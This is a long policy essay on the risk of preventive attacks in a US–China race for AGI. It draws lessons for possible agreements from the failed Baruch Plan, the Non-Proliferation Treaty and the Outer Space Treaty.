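Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison about preventive attacks, which include actions well short of war.

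Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the paper on when the risk is highest. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk would rise further if they expected the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

A monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than the race before it. A country that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a follower that attacks before anyone has it is relying on a forecast that may be wrong. The leader may also have new weapons or cyber tools that make it easier to attack its rival. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, during which the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. But its bombs gave it no easy way to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, whereas AGI might give the leader an easy way to stop a rival's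 AGI programme.

Most of the writers discussed so far worry that a desperate follower, usually China, might attack. But on Burdette and Demelash's account, the United States could be the more likely attacker if it got AGI first. Some American advice on stopping a Chinese AGI project, such as Stokes's, already includes considering military strikes on data centres, even before China develops AGI.

If the leading country might attack to keep its monopoly, a promise not to attack AI projects would protect the follower while it catches up, as well as the leader. Both sides would therefore have a reason to sign before they knew who would be first.

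Patell and Guest describe a very wide range of opinion on how likely war is, with Burdette and his colleagues at the low end and Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end.

### Equals with nuclear weapons

Preventive attacks on Iraq and Iran are weak evidence about what the United States and China would do, because a strong state usually loses much less by attacking a weak state than by attacking another strong one. In the four-year bargaining example, the declining state attacked partly because each side lost only 0.1 by fighting. If each side lost 1 instead, war would be worth 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 to the declining state. It could do just as well by accepting the whole good in the first year and nothing after that. If it lost more than 1 by fighting, it would do better not to attack, even though its rival was about to become much stronger. In a nuclear war, the United States and China would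 both lose far more than they could win.

Great powers fought preventive wars before nuclear weapons existed. Levy, in *Preventive War*, cites the view that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop the rise of Russia. They insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. If attackers often shift blame this way, historians will tend to undercount preventive wars. Levy also argues that even a limited power shift can provoke an attack if it carries a country across an important military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. AGI might look like such a threshold to a frightened government, even if progress towards it was gradual.

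The closest Cold War parallel is probably the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which President Reagan announced in March 1983. Soviet leaders had some reason to fear that they would lose their nuclear deterrent, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm his country. The Soviet Union studied countermeasures, such as decoys and more warheads, and did not attack. Its restraint is encouraging, because both countries had nuclear weapons and the shield threatened the Soviet deterrent. But many Soviet scientists doubted that the shield would work, and it would have taken decades to build. A state that expected its rival to build superintelligence within a year would have no time for countermeasures.

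Fear of nuclear war also does less to prevent small attacks than large ones. Mueller argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because the damage they would do is so obvious. Limited attacks may look safer, cheaper and easier to hide, but a small conflict can grow into a large one. So the most likely preventive action against an AI project is probably a cyberattack or quiet sabotage, and the main danger of war may come from how the victim responds.

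India and Pakistan, two nuclear rivals, have already tried to reduce that danger. Indian officials considered attacking Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in the 1980s. At the end of 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. They were deeply hostile when they made the agreement, and it has lasted through several crises. Each side knew that the other could retaliate in kind, which may be why the agreement has been easy to keep. Each government decides what to include on its list, so the lists may be incomplete.

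Mueller suggests that China might also decide against attacking because it would rather be a fast follower, letting American companies do the expensive research and then copying it. Bombing the laboratories would destroy research that Chinese spies were trying to steal. Chinese leaders might also expect to put AGI to better use than the Americans, or doubt that the US government could control a system that a private company had built.

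### Beliefs, and the evidence that would help

Whether a state attacks depends in large part on what a few leaders believe. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of reaching AGI first are easy to overstate, because armies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a modern war decisively. But this argument reduces the incentive to attack only to the extent that policymakers accept it.

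Clark points out that the more clearly experts explain to governments how powerful AI might become, the more reason those governments may have to attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure, but he concedes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it, because bold claims attract investment. Keeping governments ignorant would be a poor remedy, because they would also neglect the safety problems and could panic when they noticed what was happening.

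Sarah Kreps, who also worked on the study of attacks against nuclear programmes, thinks the confused period before AGI arrives will be the most dangerous. She argues that a faster, more open race could therefore be safer than a slow, murky one. The Debs and Monteiro model supports her case for openness, but Powell's counts against her case for speed, because a faster shift in power leaves the two sides less time to adjust their bargain.

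Researchers could improve the evidence by extending the Fuhrmann and Kreps method to countries that already have nuclear weapons. They would list every time such a country saw a rival developing something that might undermine its deterrent, including missile defences and anti-submarine weapons, and find out how often it seriously considered an attack. If these countries almost never did, even when their own experts expected the technology to work, there would be much less reason to fear a preventive war over AI. The cases in which the experts were worried would be the most useful but also the hardest to find in the archives.

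The absence of public threats between the United States and China is only weak evidence that neither is considering an attack. Historians did not publish a full account of the American debate over China's nuclear programme until more than thirty years later. Preparations may be easier to see than plans. A government considering an attack might map its rival's data centres and power supplies, ask its allies how they would react to one, as the Soviet Union did in 1969, or announce a stage of AI development that it would not tolerate.

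The first confirmed case of one country sabotaging the other's AI project would be even more informative. If the victim treated it as ordinary espionage, that would support the hope that rivals can hold each other back without a war. If the victim retaliated against targets outside the AI industry, small attacks would look much more dangerous than they do now.

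## Can rivals agree while one of them is ahead? The atomic bomb, 1944–1968

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin about it, and they refused. The United States did not use its later monopoly on the bomb to attack the Soviet Union. In June 1946 it offered to give the monopoly up, but the Soviet Union turned the offer down. The two superpowers reached their first lasting agreements on nuclear technology only after both had nuclear weapons. This history is a rough test of when rivals can agree, because people tried to limit the same technology before the American lead was visible, while it lasted and after it had gone.

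### Bohr's proposal

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, and he later published its political passages in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that the Allied lead would not last, because the project, though huge, was far smaller than anyone might have expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to make the explosive material. In a letter to Roosevelt that September, which a Soviet physics journal printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), he wrote that the Allies had a "decisive lead" but that physicists all over the world already knew the basic principles.

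Bohr thought a temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret race, governments would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another. He expected none to do so unless all received some guarantee of common security in return.

He wanted to start early because the Allies were still fighting a common enemy and because an offer made before the bomb existed would not look like a threat. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that waiting until other countries were well advanced could give the approach "the appearance of an attempt at coercion". The Americans and British could also begin talks without explaining how to build a bomb. They would only have to ask what each government would do if physics made such a weapon possible, and the discussion would help them judge whether the others were sincere.

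Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, calls Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 a disaster. Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings and seems hardly to have let Bohr explain himself. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill, but at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September, the two leaders rejected the idea. In their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they agreed to keep the project secret and to make enquiries about Bohr, in case he leaked information to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and the two leaders distrusted him mainly because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow.

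Roosevelt had made this decision without consulting his own experts. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had thought the matter "only part way through". The same month, Bush and his colleague James Conant advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years.

### The Franck Report and Stimson's memorandum

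In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a similar forecast in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They saw no way to make the lead permanent, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, was unlikely to lack uranium. They also thought that having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe, since a rival afraid of being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first.

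The committee thought that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that Americans wanted to abolish such weapons. It proposed instead a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It also argued that if agreement was impossible and a race inevitable, the United States should hide for as long as possible that the bomb worked, so that rivals would start later. Truman's government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima two months afterwards.

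Stimson had considered demanding political freedoms in the Soviet Union in return for sharing atomic energy, but that summer he concluded that the demand would cause resentment and achieve nothing. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he recommended proposing directly to Moscow that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stop making and improving bombs. The Americans would lock away the ones they had, and no government would use one unless all three agreed.

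Stimson admitted that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith, and that the Soviet Union might get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought that whether the Soviet Union was a willing partner by then mattered much more than whether it took four years or twenty to get the bomb. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

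The proposal included no inspections or penalties. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the proposal caused so much confusion in Washington that some officials thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. He retired that month. In December, Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the kind of large forum Stimson had advised against.

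### An authority to own the dangerous work

The American government still needed a plan to take to the commission. Consultants including Chester Barnard and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote one for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The consultants offered their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".

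The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and carry out all dangerous work itself. If no country was allowed its own mine or enrichment plant, finding one would be enough to prove a violation. Countries could still run power reactors and do research, under licence and inspection.

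The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could seize them all if the system collapsed. This was meant to reassure everyone, but almost all the existing plants were in the United States. A fair balance would have required building new ones in the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have been left with those if the system collapsed.

The plan also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants thought the authority could mix in another form of uranium or plutonium to make the fuel very difficult to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work well enough.

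The report's timetable was vague where the Soviet Union most needed clarity. The United States would hand over information first, then plants, and bombs last. The report gave no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not specify whether the authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

### Who would go first

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies, under the authority's supervision. He also insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of uranium and thorium, and the Americans would learn much more from it about the Soviet Union than the Soviets would learn about the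 United States.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the plan's order. Governments would ban atomic weapons first and consider how to enforce the ban afterwards, according to an online history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's treaty |
|---|---|---|
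| First step | A survey of raw materials in every country | A promise by every country not to make or use atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States keeps them until the last stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | Begins early, under a powerful authority | Comes after the ban, on terms still to be settled |
| Punishment | Swift, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |
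| Who loses most if the other side cheats | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Each government proposed an order of steps in which the other would have to trust it first. Under Baruch's terms, the United States could learn where Soviet uranium and laboratories were, then abandon the process and keep its bombs. Gromyko's terms required the United States to destroy its bombs and then hope that the Soviet Union accepted real inspections.

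Suppose a government would gain 1 from a completed agreement but lose 3 if it went first and the other side then backed out. It should go first only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the other side will follow through, and neither government was nearly that confident. If they had divided the process into ten steps and matched each other's concessions, so that each risked losing only 0.3 at any step, about 23 per cent confidence would have been enough.

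But the two sides had little they could hand over in small pieces. A map of Soviet atomic sites would have given American bomber planners a list of targets, which they badly lacked, and the Soviet Union could not have taken the information back if the talks failed. The Americans could have surrendered their bombs a few at a time, but this might have revealed how few they had, one of their most important secrets.

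In July 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Wallace also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give way.

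The commission kept talking while the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's papers to follow the Soviet side. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations later that month, but in November he asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed. The Soviet Union could still have used its veto there to block any action against itself.

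At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that a Soviet veto in the Security Council would stop the plan. The order of stages was a serious obstacle, but not the only one. In 1948 Soviet diplomats offered to bring in the ban and the controls at the same time, but the two sides still disagreed about what the controls should be.

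### Why the talks failed

Stalin probably never intended to give up the bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. Holloway thinks the Soviet proposals were meant instead to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly.

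This is a problem for the insurance argument, which predicts that the side that is behind will be eager for a deal. Stalin was behind, but he expected to catch up and thought his large army would protect him until he did, so he saw little to insure against. The American plan would also have stopped him from catching up, in return for promises he could not enforce. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he would not accept any plan that might have preserved the American advantage, even briefly.

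The American government was hardly more willing. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. General Groves wanted to keep the bomb until the world had found a way to outlaw war. Many officials were convinced that the Soviet Union was years behind, and saw little reason to trade the lead away. A joke in Washington held that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. But the scientists who had predicted a Soviet bomb in about four years were right.

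Still, a country in the lead can propose rules, as the United States did. Zaidi and Dafoe stress how unusual it was for influential people in a country with a monopoly on a new weapon to consider giving it up. They think the recent war, the horror of Hiroshima and the prestige of the atomic scientists made such a radical plan respectable for a while. But the rules the Americans proposed would have kept them ahead until the end of the process, and many of the plan's supporters lost interest as soon as it met resistance.

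Inspection would have been difficult whatever the order of the stages. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a system that would have given the Americans enough information without frightening the Soviet government. Foreign inspectors could have gathered information to guide an attack, and they would have seen much else that a dictatorship wanted to hide. They would also have worked for an international authority. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobeltsyn expected any such authority to be under American control in practice.

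Espionage did less to decide the outcome. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed American designs to Moscow. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying in early 1946 hardened American policy, but it did give opponents of sharing a good argument. Spying also left the Americans with less to offer, because Stalin was already getting some of their knowledge without an agreement.

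Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several of these causes might have been enough alone. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. The remote possibilities they think might have saved it include Stalin's death in 1945, less conflict over Europe, and rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find. The last of these supports the argument for agreeing before anyone leads, but it is speculation about a single case, with no others to compare it with.

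### Whether an approach in 1944 could have worked

Bohr's approach would have avoided some of the difficulties of 1946. In 1944 the United States had no bombs to surrender, so nobody would have had to decide when it should surrender them. The Soviet Union was an ally and was not yet running a crash programme. Telling Stalin that the project existed would also have done less harm than Churchill feared, because Stalin already knew about it from Soviet spies. Roosevelt and Churchill were keeping the secret mainly from their own public and the Germans, and Stalin could see that his allies were hiding it from him.

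But the deeper obstacles already existed. Bohr was asking for an open world, and Stalin ran one of the most closed countries on earth. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr thought opening up would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and so considered it essential to involve its government very early. Bohr's memorandum also left out nearly everything that caused trouble later, including the order of stages, the details of inspection and what to do with existing plants.

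By 1944 the United States was clearly going to get the bomb first, so it was too late for the two governments to bargain as Moorhouse's two countries do, with each thinking it might lose. Such a bargain would have had to come in 1939 or 1940, when physicists in several countries had just realised that a bomb might be possible. But Germany was then among the countries most likely to get it first, and no one could have made a deal with Hitler.

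An approach to the Soviets in 1944 probably would not have produced international control, given Stalin's hostility to inspectors. It might have made the rivalry somewhat less bitter, or led to something more limited, such as the pause in bomb-making that Stimson wanted. The Americans would also have learned something about Soviet intentions before committing themselves to a policy. But Stalin might have started his crash programme a year earlier. Since the Americans expected to lose their lead within a few years anyway, Bohr's gamble still looks better than the decision to say nothing.

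### What the powers agreed once both had the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the United Nations closed its atomic energy commission in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity. Eisenhower did not ask anyone to disarm or let inspectors into weapons plants. The Soviet government at first objected that the plan would do nothing to stop the arms race, but it joined the negotiations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957.

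The IAEA was a weaker version of the authority Oppenheimer's group had imagined. It owned no mines, and it could inspect only the civil facilities that governments placed under its safeguards. The two superpowers could accept this because it left their arsenals alone. By the end of the 1950s those arsenals held more than 10,000 warheads.

By then both governments were also worried about the bomb spreading to other countries. China tested one in 1964, and the Soviet Union was particularly anxious to keep West Germany from getting one. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 1 July 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their civil programmes. In return, the treaty gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament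 but set no deadline.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why a leader might offer a follower technology instead of money in return for restraint. If the leader promises regular payments, the follower will expect them to stop once it has fallen too far behind to be a threat. If the leader pays it all at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, so both have a reason to honor it. In the model, when the stakes are high, sharing technology sometimes works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is very large, the leader has no need to offer the follower a deal.

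By this reasoning, the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union a poor bargain. It promised peaceful atomic energy, but it would have put Soviet mines and plants under the authority while American scientists still knew how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists did not. If the plan had collapsed, the Soviet Union would have been behind the United States in the race.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although about forty could build them. Stafford and Trager think civil assistance helped to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons, but American and Soviet protection of their allies also kept many countries from wanting a bomb. Assistance has sometimes backfired. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium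 for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that other countries should not acquire nuclear weapons, and neither gave up any of its own warheads. The treaty is therefore not an example of a leader and its main rival agreeing to restrain themselves. The two countries had become able to cooperate after each could destroy the other, and they began with an agreement that required the least of them.

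### What would be different with AI

If the nuclear case is a guide, governments have two opportunities to agree, one before a lead opens and another after the follower has caught up. The second came only after the world had survived what Gubrud considered the most dangerous years of the rivalry. It arose because the Soviet Union could catch up, and because extra warheads added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a further advantage in AI would stop being useful. If a lead in AI compounded, the follower might never catch up, and the second opportunity might never come.

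It would also be harder to trade AI for restraint than it was to trade nuclear power. A government can give another country a power reactor without giving it a bomb, and inspectors can check what happens to the fuel. An AI model that designs medicines may also be able to help design weapons or better AI, so sharing it could give the follower what it had promised not to build. The idea of denatured fuel failed, which is a reason to doubt that a technical fix will separate the safe uses of AI from the dangerous ones.

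An international authority for AI would also have far more to take over. In 1946 there was no civil nuclear industry, and governments owned almost everything that mattered. Today private companies build most AI, and people across the economy already depend on it. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. Inspectors could find most of the large data centres that use these chips, but they would have much more trouble telling what the chips were doing.

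In other ways the present is more promising than 1946. American models lead Chinese ones by months, and neither government has a finished weapon to surrender. The United States and China could therefore take the same first step on the same day, such as each admitting the other's inspectors to one large data centre. Either side could then stop without having lost much.

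## Does agreeing early work? The space race and the Outer Space Treaty

The space race is one of the few cases in which rivals regulated part of a contest before they knew who would win it. In January 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbade any country to claim the Moon. This was two and a half years before anyone walked on it, when either country might still have got there first. Some American leaders had feared for a decade that whoever led in space would dominate the Earth. The two countries had reached their first lasting nuclear agreements only after both had the bomb.

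### Sputnik and the fear of a Soviet lead

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was less than two feet across and did little except send out radio signals, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Some Americans thought even more was at stake. On 7 January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, told them that the winners of the race for space would have "total control over the earth". That month an air force general, Homer Boushey, argued for a base on the Moon. A news magazine reported his speech under the title "Who Controls the Moon Controls the Earth", as The Space Review recounts. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) describes a secret air force study in 1959 of exploding a nuclear bomb on the Moon, partly to remind Soviet leaders of American strength.

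The fear soon affected American budgets. President Eisenhower had asked a panel known as the Gaither Committee to study fallout shelters, but in November 1957 it went further and warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force by 1959. It wanted to raise the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, and its most urgent proposals would have cost an extra $3–5 billion a year. Eisenhower thought much of this unnecessary. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and he knew from the pictures that it was still testing its long-range missiles and had not prepared to deploy them. But the flights were secret, so he couldn't use them to reassure the public. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), he eventually accepted about $2 billion of extra defence spending. He also founded NASA, the civilian space agency,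 and provided federal money for science and mathematics teaching.

The supposed Soviet lead, which hardly existed, also changed American missile policy and helped to bring about the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. The United States had no intercontinental missiles ready, so it arranged to put shorter-range ones in Britain, Italy and Turkey. The missiles in Turkey were one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending his own to Cuba in 1962, and Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by secretly promising to remove the ones in Turkey. By then American intelligence knew that the "missile gap" was in America's favour. In September 1961 it had estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

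The Soviet Union led in satellites only briefly. In September 1956, an American army rocket had climbed high enough to launch a satellite, but the government had given that job to a separate navy project. The Soviet rocket was powerful partly because its engineers couldn't yet make small instruments and warheads. The United States orbited its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik and had launched 31 by the end of 1960. The Soviet Union stayed ahead in human spaceflight for a few more years, and Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961. Americans reached the Moon first, in July 1969.

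Achieving one first in space did not make the next one much easier. Each Soviet success persuaded Congress to spend more, until NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966. A satellite also couldn't stop a rival from launching its own, or from retaliating with bombers if war came. Sputnik even helped the Americans by setting a precedent for the spy satellites they were developing, since no government protested when it flew overhead.

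### The ban on bombs in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Both superpowers had tested nuclear weapons in space, and both had satellites and crews to lose. In August 1963 they and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

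Bombs stationed in orbit were a separate problem. Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, on condition that inspectors could check it. A committee of Kennedy's officials advised against any ban without inspections, but they also disliked inspections, because foreign inspectors might learn about American spy satellites. No instrument of the time could detect a nuclear weapon already in orbit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the Soviet Union could develop such weapons in secret while the United States held back. Kennedy asked whether his government had to insist on inspection in every agreement, and in October 1962 he accepted a ban that each country would verify with its own intelligence.

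The Soviet government at first wanted the United States to give up its bases in Europe and Asia in return, but it dropped this demand after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been wary of demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington wouldn't make any, and Porteous reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban. On 17 October the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (resolution 1884, 1963) called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. A second resolution, in December, declared that no country could claim territory in space, but neither resolution was legally binding.

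These talks avoided the dispute over who should go first that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Neither country had bombs in orbit, so neither had to remove any before knowing what the other would do.

### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

Kennedy also proposed cooperating on the main goal of the space race, a Moon landing. He suggested a joint mission to Khrushchev in June 1961, when the Soviet Union was ahead, but Khrushchev turned it down, according to the National Park Service. Kennedy tried again at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported the same day that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted. But the Soviet press ignored the offer and Americans were sharply divided over it, according to Smithsonian magazine. In October, Khrushchev said his country had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success.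 Kennedy died a month later, and in 1964 the Soviet government secretly approved its own Moon programme.

By the insurance argument, the two governments should have been more willing to share the Moon in 1963 than in 1961, because their chances of getting there first had become more even. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said his father was coming round to the idea. But a joint flight would have required each country to show the other its rockets, which were closely related to its missiles. Agreeing on what neither would take was much easier than building something together.

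### What the treaty of 1967 forbids and permits

In February 1966 the Soviet spacecraft Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and State Department officials began to worry that people would land there before there was a binding ban on territorial claims. Johnson, by then president, proposed a treaty in May. The American ambassador to the United Nations later recalled that the drafts the two governments submitted in June were already about 80 per cent the same.

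Buono describes two serious disputes. The Americans wanted access to any base on the Moon at any time, while the Soviets would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also wanted to require any country that hosted an American satellite-tracking station to offer them the same, and several of those countries objected. The Americans eventually accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviets dropped their demand about tracking stations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and 118 countries now belong to it.

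The treaty has three main prohibitions:

- No country may claim any part of outer space, including the Moon, by declaring sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means.
- No country may put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or install them on the Moon or anywhere else in space.
- No country may build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres on the Moon or other celestial bodies.

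The treaty still allows countries to put conventional weapons in orbit, shoot down satellites, spy from space and fire nuclear missiles through it. India's delegation called the omission of conventional weapons from the ban "disastrous". The treaty also doesn't specify whether a country or company may own what it digs out of the Moon. A promise that exploration would benefit all countries was in the preamble until Brazil succeeded in moving it into the first article, but the treaty doesn't define the benefit or set any country's share.

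The Soviet Union was already exploiting one of the gaps. Two days before the signing, it successfully tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing it. Such a missile could approach the United States from the south and avoid its main warning radars. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that this didn't violate the treaty because the missile never completed an orbit and carried no nuclear warhead in the tests. The Soviet Union ended the tests in 1971. A Russian military report of 1991 suggested that the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defence to evade, not because of international law.

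### Why both governments signed

In 1966, neither side knew who would land people on the Moon first. The Soviet Union had made the first soft landing and put the first spacecraft into lunar orbit, while American astronauts were learning to dock spacecraft, which a Moon flight would require. By signing the Outer Space Treaty, each side gave up its chance of owning the Moon and removed the risk that its rival would own it. This was a good exchange for any government that feared its rival owning the Moon more than it wanted to own the Moon itself.

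The two governments also gave up little by signing the treaty. Bombs in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than missiles on land or in submarines. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, had said in 1962 that putting bombs in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy". By 1963 the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had stopped objecting to American ones, so both governments wanted rules that allowed them. When senators asked whether the treaty would restrict American forces, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, assured them that it would not.

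Each country could also check some of what the other did. A territorial claim is easy to detect because it has no effect unless a government announces it. Bombs in orbit were harder to detect, because each side could track the other's satellites but could not see inside them. Cyrus Vance, Gilpatric's successor, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union might orbit a few nuclear weapons without being caught, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. The United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967, so ten hidden Soviet bombs would hardly have changed the balance of power. Poor verification was enough for the two governments because only a large violation would have mattered, and a large one would have been hard to hide.

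### The Moon Agreement and its rivals

In 1979 the United Nations adopted a second treaty, the Moon Agreement, to try to settle who would gain from mining. The treaty called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". Once mining became feasible, member countries would have to set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

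Nobody could mine the Moon in 1979, but opponents of the Moon Agreement in the United States took the possibility seriously. The L-5 Society, which wanted to build colonies in space, lobbied against the agreement along with aerospace companies. They argued that no company would invest in mining if it had to share the proceeds and the technology. The society's lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, also complained that nobody knew what "common heritage" would require, and told senators not to buy "a pig in a poke". Ronald Reagan's administration opposed the agreement, and neither the Soviet Union nor China joined it. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* counts 18 countries that did. The United Nations records that Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, which left 17.

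The Moon Agreement was written when mining the Moon was still decades away, but everyone could already guess which countries might one day do it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had protected each superpower from the other, whereas the Moon Agreement would have required the countries with rockets to give up part of their gains to countries that could offer them little in return.

Some countries have since written their own rules. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its companies own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan had passed similar laws by 2021. Finnigan (2023) explains that a practice can become customary international law if enough countries adopt it, and considers this process more flexible than a treaty.

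The United States has also gathered support for the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles named after NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Under the Accords, extracting resources does not in itself count as claiming territory, and countries may announce "safety zones" around their operations to prevent harmful interference. Eight countries signed in October 2020 (SpacePolicyOnline, *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords*, 2026). Türkiye became the 71st signatory on 31 August 2026 (NASA, 2026), although it is also a party to the Moon Agreement, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*).

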